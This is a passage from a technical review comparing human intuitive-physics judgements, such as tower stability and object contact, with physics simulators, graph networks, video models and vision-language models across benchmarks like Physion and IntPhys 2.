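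Position noise also makes corners look risky, because an error in either direction can move the centre past an edge. With the 0.1 m error that Zhang and colleagues used, a 1 m cube centred 0.1 m inside one edge would look stable 76% of the time. At a corner, 0.1 m inside two edges, it would look stable 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 58% of the time. This noise would round the corners of the area judged stable, but not turn it by 45 degrees. Bahr and colleagues suggest that people consider what would happen if something disturbed the stack, since a cube on a corner can fall in more directions. The random push in the IPE is a similar idea.

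Researchers can also put the randomness elsewhere in the simulation. The model in *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference* varies the direction of gravity from run to run, which would also topple precarious towers. Researchers therefore can't tell from the bias which quantity people are uncertain about.

People's bias towards expecting a fall remains a useful test, because a model can fit their answers well overall and still get the bias wrong. Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability*, asked adults and children which way a tilted object would fall. Models of the object's geometry and a pretrained image network, ResNet-50, accounted well for the answers without simulation. Yet Bahr and colleagues note that people leaned towards expecting a fall, while all of these models leaned slightly the other way.

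### Towers of three and five blocks

In their last experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested the networks on 200 three-block towers and 200 five-block towers without further training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each height.

| | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 5 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.5 | 68.5 | 59.0 |
| IPE | 72.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| LeNet, 200,000 images | 50.5 | 88.5 | 64.0 |
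| Pretrained AlexNet, 200,000 images | 51.0 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Pretrained AlexNet, 1,000 images | 55.0 | 71.0 | 72.0 |

AlexNet beats people by almost 20 points on five-block towers, so the networks aren't worse at every new height. They differ from people in how their accuracy changes with height. People and the IPE become less accurate with each added block, whereas all the networks are more accurate with five blocks than with three. This is true even of the AlexNet trained on 1,000 images, which is about as accurate as people on four blocks.

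Someone guessing on 200 towers would usually score between 43% and 57%. The networks' scores on three blocks are in that range, but so is the IPE's score on five. The IPE's four-block score is 6 points lower than in the first experiment, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why. Small differences in the table therefore mean little. But AlexNet scores higher than people at five blocks and lower at three, and both gaps are much too large to be chance.

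The researchers also adapted the IPE, but not the networks, to the new heights. They extended its vision program to work out the number of blocks, and set the strength of the push to ten times that number. This was reasonable because it kept the effect of the push similar as the tower's mass changed. However, a fixed push of 40 would have shaken three-block towers harder for their weight and five-block towers less. The IPE's accuracy would then probably have fallen less steeply with height, so its match with people depends partly on this choice.

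The reason the networks failed on three blocks is also unclear. A network that gives the same answer for every tower scores 50%, and the researchers don't report separate scores for stable and unstable towers at the new heights. To keep half of the towers falling, they had to change the spread of the offsets, because three-block towers need larger offsets than four-block ones to fall as often. If a network had learned to associate large offsets with falling, it might have predicted a fall for nearly every three-block tower. It could still have partly distinguished stable towers from unstable ones, but with too low a threshold for predicting a fall.

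PhysNet is evidence that more varied training helps. After training on towers of two and four blocks, it was right about 84.5% of three-block towers. The MIT networks had trained on only one height, though they also differed from PhysNet in other ways. Pretraining on photographs didn't make up for the narrower training, since the pretrained AlexNet was also at chance on three blocks.

The experiment supports the conclusion that feedforward networks of that period, when trained on towers of a single height, did not generalise to other heights as people did. It doesn't establish a limit on neural networks in general. Zhang and colleagues say that more varied training might bring such networks closer to people, and that networks with internal loops might be able to carry out a mental simulation.

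### Later results with people and pretrained networks

People's scores depend heavily on the display. Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez (2019), in *Human-Like Judgments of Stability Emerge from Purely Perceptual Features*, generated towers by the MIT method and found that people were right about 94% of two-block towers and 79.8% of six-block ones. Their average was about 84%. Since half the towers were stable, people must have judged at least 68% of the stable ones correctly, even if they made no mistakes on the unstable ones. The figure for stable towers in the MIT experiment was 38%. A clearer camera angle may be part of the reason for the difference. The strong bias found in 2016 is therefore not a fixed property of human judgement, and a network shouldn't have to reproduce its exact size.

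In a second paper from the same year, *Shared Representations of Stability in Humans, Supervised, & Unsupervised Neural Networks*, the same researchers took a network trained to recognise photographs, kept its visual features fixed and trained only a classifier on top. The classifier judged 87.7% of the towers correctly, and its confidence that a tower was stable correlated at 0.81 with the share of people who called it stable. Features learned for another purpose can therefore support fairly human-like answers.

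Conwell and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on a single tower height, so their results don't show whether the classifiers generalise to new heights. They reply to this kind of objection by arguing that the IPE also has settings made for the tower task, such as its push. That is a fair criticism of the IPE, but people judge new heights without retraining, and a full model of human judgement has to explain how.

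In *Humans and deep neural networks can use perceptual features*, Aulet, Konuk and Cantlon (2024) trained six pretrained networks on 8,000 tower images. All six stayed above chance when the number of blocks or the viewpoint changed, which is evidence against a general inability to transfer what they learned. But they also stayed above chance on pictures cut into a 10 × 10 grid and scrambled. A scrambled picture no longer shows which block rests on which, so some of the networks' success must come from visual cues other than the tower's structure.

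### Models that read images and text

Vision-language models learn from far more varied pictures than PhysNet did, but the early ones still did poorly on PhysNet's real towers. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues tested five of them in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023). The best, GPT-4V, did only slightly better than chance, while people were right 65.6% of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced all five.

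Further training on towers helps, but mostly with similar towers. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen2-VL family on 10,000 computer-drawn towers of two to four blocks. The models correctly judged 68% to 83% of new towers at those heights. Accuracy fell on towers of five to seven blocks but stayed above that of the models without this training. On photographs of real towers, the larger model beat chance only with four blocks.

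People's accuracy in the same study was 62% with two blocks, 71% with three, 68% with four and 56% with seven. So although accuracy fell steadily from three blocks to five in the MIT experiment, people can find two-block towers harder than three-block ones.

The researchers also trained a model on people's answers instead of the true outcomes. Its agreement with people, corrected for chance, rose from 0.17 to 0.35 on drawn towers and from 0.10 to 0.31 on real ones. Training on people's judgements can therefore make a network agree with them more, without a physics engine. The researchers don't report whether the model acquired the bias against stable towers. If it did, the bias would no longer distinguish simulators from networks.

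A newer model, Qwen3-VL, did much better on its training task but had the same difficulty with photographs. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, versions trained to judge drawn towers were right 94% to 97% of the time on new drawings but only about 60% on photographs of real towers. Other versions learned to move a displaced top block back to the centre of its tower, and scored almost the maximum of 20 points. They scored about zero when the block started on the floor, although the task still required only a sideways distance. The researchers had expected a model to learn more general physics by trying moves and receiving rewards than by being shown correct moves, but trying moves gave no reliable advantage.

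What a network learns about stability may apply to only one kind of scene. In *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain*, Pramod, Cohen and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell stable from unstable scenes using the features of ResNet-50, a network that recognises photographs. The classifiers were right 60.1% of the time for block towers, 75% for photographs of everyday objects and 71.4% for photographs of people in precarious positions. Classifiers trained on one kind of scene and tested on another performed close to chance.

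## Holding out whole kinds of event

A network trained on four-block towers has seen thousands of stacks, so a tower of five is a new case of a familiar event. A harder test leaves a whole kind of event out of training. Researchers might train a model on stacks, dominoes and falling objects, and test it on objects that roll across a surface. The same few laws govern all of these events, so the model should be able to predict rolling if it has learned those laws, but not if it has learned only what unstable stacks look like.

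Failure on this test is harder to interpret than success. The held-out events may involve shapes, speeds or materials that the other events lack, and a model with roughly the right rules could still fail on those. The comparison also depends on what each model had to learn, because a hand-coded simulator contains the rules for rolling before anyone fits it to data.

### The Physion benchmark

The eight kinds of event in *Physion* are rows of dominoes, stacks that may topple, collisions, containers, falling objects, linked objects, rolling or sliding objects, and draped cloth. The question is always whether a red object will touch a yellow one before everything comes to rest. Contact is a proxy for the outcome that matters in the scene, such as whether a tower fell or a bowl held a ball. Each kind has 150 test videos, half of which end in contact, so guessing scores 50%.

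Bear and colleagues recruited 800 people, 100 for each kind of event, and excluded 112 of them, mostly for failing attention checks. The others watched the first 1.5 seconds of each video and then answered yes or no. They had only ten practice videos with feedback. Their accuracy ranged from 64% for linked objects to 88% for rolling. Bear and colleagues report 71% overall, although their figures for the eight kinds average about 75%.

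Bear and colleagues trained the models in three ways: on all eight kinds of event, on only the kind used in the test, or on the seven other kinds, which is the hold-out test. Three of the models were graph networks that received the true positions and velocities of particles on every object. They ran a rollout and answered "yes" if particles of the two objects ended up close enough together. The pixel-based models received video and needed an extra classifier, trained on 1,000 labelled videos of each kind of event, to turn their internal activity into an answer.

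The table compares people with the graph network DPI-Net and with one of the two best pixel-based models. The pixel-based model combines an image network, DeiT, with a recurrent network that predicts what comes next. Figures are percentages of correct answers, and the last column gives the interval Bear and colleagues report for DPI-Net.

| Kind of event | People | DeiT model | DPI-Net | DPI-Net, interval |
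|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling | 88 | 62 | 79 | 77–82 |
| Collisions | 81 | 68 | 85 | 73–95 |
| Containers | 77 | 67 | 71 | 70–72 |
| Stacks | 76 | 69 | 63 | 48–71 |
| Falling objects | 74 | 61 | 76 | 73–77 |
| Dominoes | 69 | 66 | 72 | 48–84 |
| Draped cloth | 68 | 61 | 56 | 43–62 |
| Linked objects | 64 | 59 | 66 | 62–68 |

The graph networks averaged 70% to 71% and the best pixel-based models about 64%. Bear and colleagues call the graph networks' generalisation strong because the networks stayed well above chance overall even when they had not been trained on the tested event.

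DPI-Net seems to fail on some kinds of event despite that average. Its interval reaches down to chance only for stacks, dominoes and cloth. In a separate test, Bear and colleagues trained DPI-Net on one kind of event at a time and found that these same three were hard for it to predict unless they were in the training data. The wide intervals therefore probably reflect the difference between training schemes. If so, the network could predict rolling and falling after training on other events, but could not predict how a row of dominoes behaves. The other kinds of event may include too few long chains of contact for a network to learn them accurately.

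Leaving the tested event out of the main training made no significant difference for the pixel-based models. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it sounds, because these models were not very accurate to begin with and their accuracy had little room to fall. Their extra classifiers also seem to have been trained on labelled videos of the omitted event.

### Whether perception is the obstacle

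Bear and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck for pixel-based models is extracting the physical scene from the images. The graph networks' higher scores are consistent with this, because those networks received exact three-dimensional positions, including those of surfaces hidden from the camera. Neither people nor pixel-based models get this information.

Two other results suggest that perception is only part of the problem. The pixel-based models' accuracy rose by about nine percentage points when they received the whole video, so their visual features were more useful for recognising a contact that had happened than for predicting one. Adding the models' own predictions of the future to what they had extracted from the first 1.5 seconds did not improve accuracy, so whatever they had learned about motion did not help them predict contact.

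The graph networks' mistakes are further evidence of this. The networks did not have to interpret images, yet they were wrong almost 30% of the time, while a perfect simulator with the complete state would always be right. In one network, small errors built up over long rollouts until solid objects deformed and their particles scattered. People were slightly more accurate from video alone, so the networks made worse use of far better information.

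The two groups of models differ in training and design as well as input. The graph networks learned from the true future state of every particle, and their design assumes separate objects that affect one another. A cleaner test of perception would give the same graph network either exact states or states estimated from video, and measure how much accuracy it loses with the estimates. Ferrara ran a similar test on language models in *DominoBench* and found that exact coordinates barely helped.

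### Likeness to people in Physion

More accurate models also gave answers more like people's, and the graph networks came closest. Part of this link follows from accuracy alone. Suppose people are right 75% of the time and a model's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. A model that is right 60% of the time will agree with a person on 55% of the videos, and one that is right 75% of the time will agree on 62.5%. If people and models each answer "yes" half the time, Cohen's kappa rises from 0.10 to 0.25.

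The videos that people get wrong are more informative. Fewer than a third of people were right on about 10% of the videos, often because an object was teetering or because something unlikely happened after the clip stopped. On these videos, the graph networks' answers did not correlate with people's. This is probably because the networks had exact positions, which also explained the noiseless simulator's results in the tower experiments. Bear and colleagues suggest adding noise to the graph networks. None of the models they tested agreed with people as well as people agree with one another.

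### One set of noise levels for seven kinds of event

Researchers had usually fitted the intuitive physics engine with new noise settings for each kind of event, so a good fit might show only that the settings were flexible. *Probabilistic simulation supports generalizable intuitive physics* (Wang, Jedoui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a single set of noise settings would work for all the rigid events in *Physion*, that is, everything except the draped cloth.

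In Wang and colleagues' first experiment, 350 people, 50 for each kind of event, watched 0.45 seconds of each video and predicted whether the target object would reach a yellow area. After 33 people were excluded for failing attention checks, the rest were right 81% of the time. They tended to make errors on the same videos, and the average answers of two random halves of the group had a correlation of 0.94. Dominoes were the easiest (84%) and rolling the hardest (74%), whereas people did best on rolling in the original *Physion* experiment. How hard people find a kind of event therefore depends a great deal on the particular clips.

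The IPE received the three-dimensional scene and ran it in the Unity engine with six noise settings. Two controlled errors in horizontal position, one controlled errors in rotation, and one controlled errors in mass. The other two controlled random changes in the strength and direction of collision forces. For each video, the model ran 20 simulations of 2.5 seconds.

Wang and colleagues fitted the six settings to people's answers in two ways. In the first, they used a fifth of the videos of each kind and tested on the rest. In the second, they used videos of six kinds and tested on the seventh, repeating this seven times so that each kind was left out once.

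| | Fitted on all seven kinds | Tested on the kind left out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 83% | 81% |
| Correlation with people's answers | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The noisy simulator predicted people's answers better than the true outcomes alone did. So the noise made the model's errors more like people's, even on a kind of event left out of the fitting.

In a second experiment, another 245 people, 35 for each kind of event, made a more detailed prediction by placing a disc where they thought the object would first touch the yellow area. The model kept the noise settings from the first experiment. Wang and colleagues measured distances in units of the spread of people's placements. The model's predictions were 1.07 units from people's average placement, or 1.10 for kinds of event left out of the fitting, while the true contact point was 1.39 units away. Placements by two random halves of the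 participants were only 0.50 units apart. The model therefore matched people's placements better than the true contact point did, but it missed much of what those placements had in common.

### What the networks were up against

Wang and colleagues tested nine neural networks on the same questions. Six passed features to a recurrent network that predicted the next frame. Four of these extracted their features from flat images, and two were designed to recover three-dimensional structure. The other three networks learned to predict video directly. A simple classifier then turned each network's activity into an answer.

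None of the networks was as accurate as people, and none matched people's answers as well as the IPE did. All did noticeably worse when their training left out the kind of event being tested, and many then scored only slightly above chance. In the second experiment, most still scored above chance, so some of what they had learned carried over to the kind of event they hadn't seen.

Wang and colleagues also tried to predict the answers from the objects' positions, rotations, sizes, shapes and speeds when the clip stopped, without predicting any motion. This worked fairly well for familiar kinds of event but not for a new kind. A good score on familiar events can therefore come from visible cues, such as an object's direction, that mean something different in another kind of scene.

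The comparison supports the IPE as a description of people better than it supports a ranking of simulators over networks. The IPE and the networks faced very different tasks:

| | IPE | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Three-dimensional state | Pixels |
| Rules of motion | Already in the engine | Learned from video |
| Fitted to | People's answers | True outcomes |
| New in the hold-out test | Six noise settings | Almost everything about the event |

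The simulator that generated the *Physion* videos is itself built on Unity, so the IPE had nearly the right physics for every kind of event, including the one that Wang and colleagues left out. Only its noise settings had to generalise. They did, which suggests that people's uncertainty about positions, masses and collisions is similar in many kinds of scene. This doesn't show whether anyone could learn the rules of rolling from other events.

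The comparison of correlations with people's answers is also uneven, because only the IPE could learn where people go wrong. Training the networks' classifiers on people's answers would have made it fairer. In the tower experiments of Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, such training raised a model's agreement with people considerably.

The most important model missing from the comparison is a graph network that receives the same three-dimensional scene as the IPE, with the same six kinds of noise. Wang and colleagues say they plan to test graph networks. If such a network matched people on a kind of event it had not been trained on, the case for hand-written rules in a model of the mind would be much weaker. DPI-Net's apparent trouble with dominoes and stacks suggests that a graph network might not match people in this way.

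### Measuring a model's surprise

Generalisation takes a different form for video models, which train on huge collections of ordinary video and then face test scenes without practice. Researchers usually test them with violation of expectation, a method from infant research. An infant watches two matched events, one of them impossible. In the impossible event, for example, a ball might roll behind a screen and be gone when the screen drops. If infants look longer at the impossible event, psychologists take this as a sign of surprise.

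A model's surprise is the difference between what it predicted and what the video shows. The model passes a pair of videos, one possible and one impossible, if its surprise is greater for the impossible one, so guessing scores 50%.

Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, used this method with training videos that contained none of the test objects, no collisions and nothing resembling the infant experiments. Their model, ADEPT, represents each object as a rough ellipsoid and predicts its motion with a physics engine. The engine handles impossible events by allowing a small chance that an object will appear, vanish or change speed for no reason. ADEPT was right on 79% of the comparisons, while three networks without explicit objects scored between 47% and 63%. As with the IPE, much of the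 physics was built into the engine.

V-JEPA, a model from Meta with no physics engine, learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. It predicts a compressed description of each part instead of its pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the exact pattern of leaves in the wind. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA on three sets of paired videos. It scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A model that predicts pixels and two models that answer in text did little better than untrained networks.

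V-JEPA did well when an object vanished or changed shape, but in GRASP it did no better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects pass through each other. Those are the rules that a simulator of moving objects needs most. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model failed these tests mainly because its input had a low frame rate. Untrained networks scored 58% on GRASP's support test, which means that the test's video pairs differ in ways unrelated to physics.

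Unlike *Physion*, these tests don't hold out whole kinds of event. The model has not trained on the test videos, but its two million training clips of everyday life must include plenty of rolling, dropping and toppling. A high score would show that a model can apply what it learned from real scenes to artificial ones, which is useful, but not that it can predict a kind of event absent from its training.

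### Harder videos and a repaired benchmark

Later in 2025, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues published *IntPhys 2*, a harder test with realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Its 1,416 videos cover four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick obstacle in the way, and either goes straight or changes course. Going straight is possible only without the obstacle, and changing course is possible only with it. A model therefore can't succeed by learning that one of the two motions is always impossible.

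The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| Cosmos (video generator) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (answers in text) | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |

V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, scored highest, but only slightly above chance. The held-out set has 172 pairs, so guessing would usually score between 42% and 58%. The main-set figures are also slightly too high, because they are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings.

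The comparison with people favoured the video models in one way, because they only had to choose between two matched videos, while each person judged one video at a time. It also put the models at a disadvantage, because the videos last about ten seconds and the models process only 16 to 32 frames at a time. An object can therefore stay hidden for longer than a model's memory lasts, so some of the failures may be failures of memory. The score on videos with long disappearances is still a fair measure of what these models can do.

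The drop now looks less steep because of a problem with the original IntPhys. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (November 2026) reports that its videos contain a splicing artefact that a model can use as a shortcut. A repaired version keeps the same pairs and changes only the pixels. On the repaired videos, one version of V-JEPA 2 fell from 87.3% to 69.4%, while a larger version stayed at about 64%. The original V-JEPA's 98% comes from the flawed videos, so it may also be too high. Every model in the newer comparison was still near chance on IntPhys 2.

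The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of model. The same version of V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5% on IntPhys 2 in the tests by Bordes and colleagues and 53.8% in the November 2026 comparison. The gap was larger on GRASP, where V-JEPA scored 66% when Garrido and colleagues chose the length of preceding video that worked best for each property, and 50.7% when *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed arrangement for every property. That paper's own model, improved by training on physical measurements, scored 57.8%. Researchers who claim that a video model understands some physical principle should say whether anyone tuned the test to the model.

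### Surprise about the wrong thing

A model can pass a pair of possible and impossible events for reasons unrelated to the violation. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* describes a check for this. A sphere falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at that height or keeps falling. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and falling further is possible only through the opening.

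V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher when the sphere stopped, whatever was underneath it. Over the opening, this looks like a correct response to an object hanging in the air. On the platform it is wrong, because a normal landing produced more error than a sphere passing through a solid surface. With a single cut-off for "impossible", the model classified 81% of the opening cases correctly but only 27% of the platform cases. A benchmark with only openings would have made V-JEPA 2 appear to understand support.

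Large violations may be easier to detect. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a small model whose error was higher when an object jumped to a random place than when it moved normally. But the tests that revealed V-JEPA 2's mistake also showed that a change of colour raises this model's error, so a high error does not by itself identify a physical violation.

Another check is where in the video the surprise occurs. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the time and place of each violation, measured the prediction error only there, and compared the result with the usual average over the whole video. For a V-JEPA model early in its training on video from children's head cameras, the two measures disagreed on 28.7% of 150 pairs. Only the whole-video average was right on 19 pairs, and only the local measure was right on 24. By the end of training the two agreed on about 89%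 of pairs, so the problem is more serious for some models than others. But for one fully trained model, accuracy on continuous motion fell from about 80% to 54% when Xu and Cai counted only the error at the violation.

### Learning from children's video

Infants learn what to expect of objects from far less visual experience than these models receive, and from a different kind. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, December 2025) tested whether the kind of video explains why infants need less. A V-JEPA model trained on 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three young children scored 50% on IntPhys 2. In the same tests, V-JEPA 2, which had trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%, and a version of V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of online instructional video scored 54%.

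Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough. The scores are consistent with that but are weak evidence for it, because a test can't show which training data are better when every model scores near chance. The recordings are also a small sample of childhood. A baby who is awake for 12 hours a day has had more than 4,000 hours of experience by its first birthday, and has spent many of them pushing, dropping and grasping things. Su and colleagues mention both limits, and suggest that a child's own movements may be essential to learning.

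Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got much better results from the same kind of recording, with a different design and a different test. Their model receives one complete video frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what the objects look like, so the fragments of the later one mainly add information about how things have moved. Researchers can then move a fragment and see what the model moves with it. If they shift one patch of a cup and the model moves the whole cup, it has treated the cup as one object.

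Aw and colleagues trained one version on 868 hours of video from 34 children. They tested it on short scenes in which a hand moves one or two objects, for example by pushing one into another or pulling away the object underneath. The model was right on nearly 100% of scenes in most categories. So was the standard V-JEPA 2, but a V-JEPA 2 trained on the children's video was not, so the design of the model made a difference with this sort of data.

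The near-perfect scores don't contradict the chance-level scores on IntPhys 2, because they come from a much easier task. Each prediction covers less than half a second, and the model is given the hand's final position. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true later frame than the earlier frame is, so the model only has to do better than assuming that nothing moved. Nothing disappears from view for longer than the model's memory lasts, and nothing depends on mass. Doing well on this task is good evidence that a model can learn from a child's view how objects in contact move together, but not that it can predict how a row of dominoes will fall.

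### Video generators and models that answer in text

Programs that generate video from text are harder to test for surprise. *LikePhys* (2025) explains that the usual method needs a model that can continue a given video, and many generators accept only text. Researchers therefore often examine the videos that the generators produce. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that in recent evaluations, making video generators larger did not enable them to extend basic mechanics beyond the range of their training data. The generators instead produced something like the nearest familiar example. *Phantom* (2026) also describes this as imitating remembered cases instead of applying general rules.

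In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, researchers could tell from a video generator's internal activity whether a video was physically plausible, even when the generator's own videos broke the same physical laws. A network that generates poor videos may therefore still have information about physics.

Newer general-purpose models can judge plausibility to some extent. *WorldPhy* (November 2026) compared their ratings of robot videos with 1,400 human ratings. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same rating as people 71.1% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 66.8%. These models are far stronger than the ones in the first IntPhys 2 results, but the scores can't be compared directly, because rating the faults in a finished video is a different task from spotting the impossible video in a matched pair.

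The generators fail on values outside the training range, which is a different problem from handling new combinations of familiar things. Suppose a generator has trained on balls rolling down ramps and cubes sliding across tables, at the same range of speeds. A cube on a ramp would be a new combination of a familiar shape, surface and range of speeds. A network that copies the nearest example might make the cube roll. To test for this, researchers would have to control the training data, as Bear and colleagues did.

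## Comparing judgements scene by scene and looking inside the network

Researchers test whether a network judges scenes as people do by comparing its answers with people's answers for each scene. Some also examine activity inside networks and brains.

### How much agreement two scores allow

Two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question whenever exactly one of them is right. Li and colleagues reported scores of 73.2% for V-JEPA 2 and 74.2% for people. Two judges with these scores would disagree on only 1% of the questions if their errors overlapped as much as possible. If they never got the same question wrong, their error rates of 26.8% and 25.8% would add up, and they would disagree on 52.6%.

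If the two judges' errors are independent, their agreement falls in between. Both are right on 0.732 × 0.742 = 54.3% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.268 × 0.258 = 6.9%, so they agree on 61.2%.

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. Its value depends on what counts as chance. Geirhos and colleagues mark every answer right or wrong and use the agreement expected if the judges' errors were independent, which is 61.2% here. Li and colleagues compare the "yes" and "no" answers directly, so chance agreement is 50% if both judges say "yes" about half the time. The table gives both versions for judges with these two scores, and its third row uses the 73.6% agreement that Li and colleagues found.

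| Errors | Agreement | Kappa on errors | Kappa on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 47.4% | −0.36 | −0.05 |
| Independent | 61.2% | 0 | 0.22 |
| V-JEPA 2 and people | 73.6% | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Coincide as far as possible | 99.0% | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Higher accuracy alone raises kappa on answers, so the published figure of 0.48 between V-JEPA 2 and people should be compared with 0.22, not zero.

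### The comparison of three networks with people

Li and colleagues tested three encoders, networks that turn images or video into lists of numbers. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 process video, while DINOv2 processes one image at a time. Each encoder had about 307 million parameters and received eight frames from the first 1.5 seconds of each clip. They froze the encoders and trained eight probes on each, starting every probe from different random numbers. They trained the probes on about 8,000 labelled scenes and tested them on 1,200.

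For each test scene, they compared the majority answer of the eight probes with that of about 100 people. The last row of the table compares random halves of the human sample with each other.

| | Right | Disagrees with people's majority | Kappa on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 73.2% | 26.4% | 0.48 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 67.7% | 30.0% | 0.40 |
| DINOv2 | 66.9% | 30.2% | 0.40 |
| People (half against half) | 74.2% | 4.8% | 0.91 |

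Two sets of four probes on one encoder gave fairly consistent answers, with a kappa of 0.80 between the sets, so random differences between probes explain only a small part of the disagreement with people.

The nearly equal totals for V-JEPA 2 and people hide large differences between kinds of event:

| Kind of event | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAEv2 | DINOv2 | People | V-JEPA 2 minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
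| Linked objects | 75.6 | 72.7 | 60.7 | 63.8 | +11.8 |
| Containers | 80.8 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 76.0 | +4.8 |
| Towers | 80.3 | 75.8 | 72.2 | 75.5 | +4.8 |
| Collisions | 83.8 | 77.8 | 70.6 | 80.3 | +3.5 |
| Falling objects | 69.7 | 66.4 | 66.2 | 74.0 | −4.3 |
| Draped cloth | 60.9 | 55.5 | 61.1 | 67.7 | −6.8 |
| Dominoes | 58.2 | 44.8 | 57.5 | 68.7 | −10.5 |
| Rolling or sliding | 75.9 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 87.7 | −11.8 |

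Li and colleagues suggest that the networks do well where the visible geometry is enough and badly where the task requires working out a chain of future events. The results for dominoes fit this explanation. V-JEPA 2 did hardly better on them than DINOv2, which analyses each frame separately, so the video network seems to have gained little from seeing motion. Linked objects, V-JEPA 2's clearest success, fit less well because DINOv2 scored 15 points lower on them, which Li and colleagues attribute to the importance of motion in these scenes. If motion is essential, V-JEPA 2's high score is poor evidence that it relies on static geometry. The result for rolling is also uncertain, because some scenes with ledges depend on how the computer draws them.

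To look for differences in strategy, the researchers described every scene with 37 physical measurements. Some were visible from the start, such as the number of objects, and others came from the motion before the clip stopped or from what happened afterwards. They fitted a weighted sum of these measurements to predict which scenes each judge got right. The three networks had similar weights, with cosine similarities between 0.60 and 0.75, where 1 means the same pattern of weights. The networks' weights were less similar to people's, at only 0.27 to 0.34, which could be chance. The networks' success depended more than people's on whether the target object was moving when the clip stopped, and less on the number of distracting objects.

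A second analysis used 89 measurements of each scene to predict how far the networks' answers would differ from people's. The 66 that describe what the clip showed predicted this worse than guessing the average difference every time (*R*² = −0.32). The 23 that describe what happened after the clip stopped did better (*R*² = 0.29). Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks and people differ more in how they treat the unseen future than in how they perceive the scene.

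### Whether the networks' strategy is non-human

Agreement between the networks and people is more than 12 percentage points above what chance would produce for judges with these scores. With 1,200 scenes, chance agreement would vary by only about 1.4 points, so the networks and people do not answer independently. Some of the overlap must come from scenes that are hard for everyone, but the networks share a substantial part of people's pattern of errors.

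The 4.8% disagreement between halves of the human sample is a strict standard because each half's answer is the majority view of about 50 people. Suppose 60% of all people would say "yes" to a scene. Two people picked at random would agree 52% of the time, barely above chance, while two groups of 50 would reach the same majority about 82% of the time. Taking a majority removes most of the variation between individuals, but eight probes on one frozen encoder are like one person answering eight times.

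A fairer standard is how often a single person disagrees with the majority, and the published figures allow a rough estimate. On scenes where most people were wrong, the average person was right 30.7% of the time and so sided with the majority 69.3% of the time. If these scenes make up a fifth of the total, which is about what the other figures imply, people must have been right about 85% of the time on the rest. The typical person then disagrees with the majority on

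0.2 × 30.7% + 0.8 × 15% ≈ 18%

of the scenes. V-JEPA 2 still differs from the majority more often than such a person does, but the comparison is 26% against 18%, not 26% against 5%.

A perfect predictor would disagree with the majority on every scene where the majority is wrong, which is a fifth of all scenes under the same assumption. V-JEPA 2 was right on 50.4% of those scenes. Li and colleagues point out that coin tosses would do as well on scenes chosen for being hard for people, so this result doesn't show that the model predicts physics better than people do.

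Training pushed the probes in the same direction. They learned from thousands of true outcomes, whereas people had ten practice videos. Training on true outcomes teaches a probe to avoid the mistakes people consistently make. The probes were also right on 90.6% of their training scenes but only 73.2% of the test scenes, so they had partly memorised the training set. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the probes rather than from V-JEPA 2 itself. Fitting probes to people's answers would show whether the encoder contains the information needed to answer as people do.

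Networks were certain where people were divided about three times as often as the reverse. This finding has a similar weakness. The 100 people differ in eyesight, attention and experience, while the probes differ only in their random starting numbers, so one would expect the probes to agree more.

The feature analysis is correlational, and the measurements taken after the clip stopped are related to the correct answer by construction. Two judges who never imagine the future would still disagree most about scenes with surprising endings, because rules of thumb fail there and small differences between them matter. The same objection applies to another of the study's comparisons. In the 3.2% of scenes where the objects were already touching when the clip stopped, V-JEPA 2 disagreed with people 10.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% for the other scenes. That is about four disagreements in 38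 scenes, and these scenes are easy for any method because the answer is already visible.

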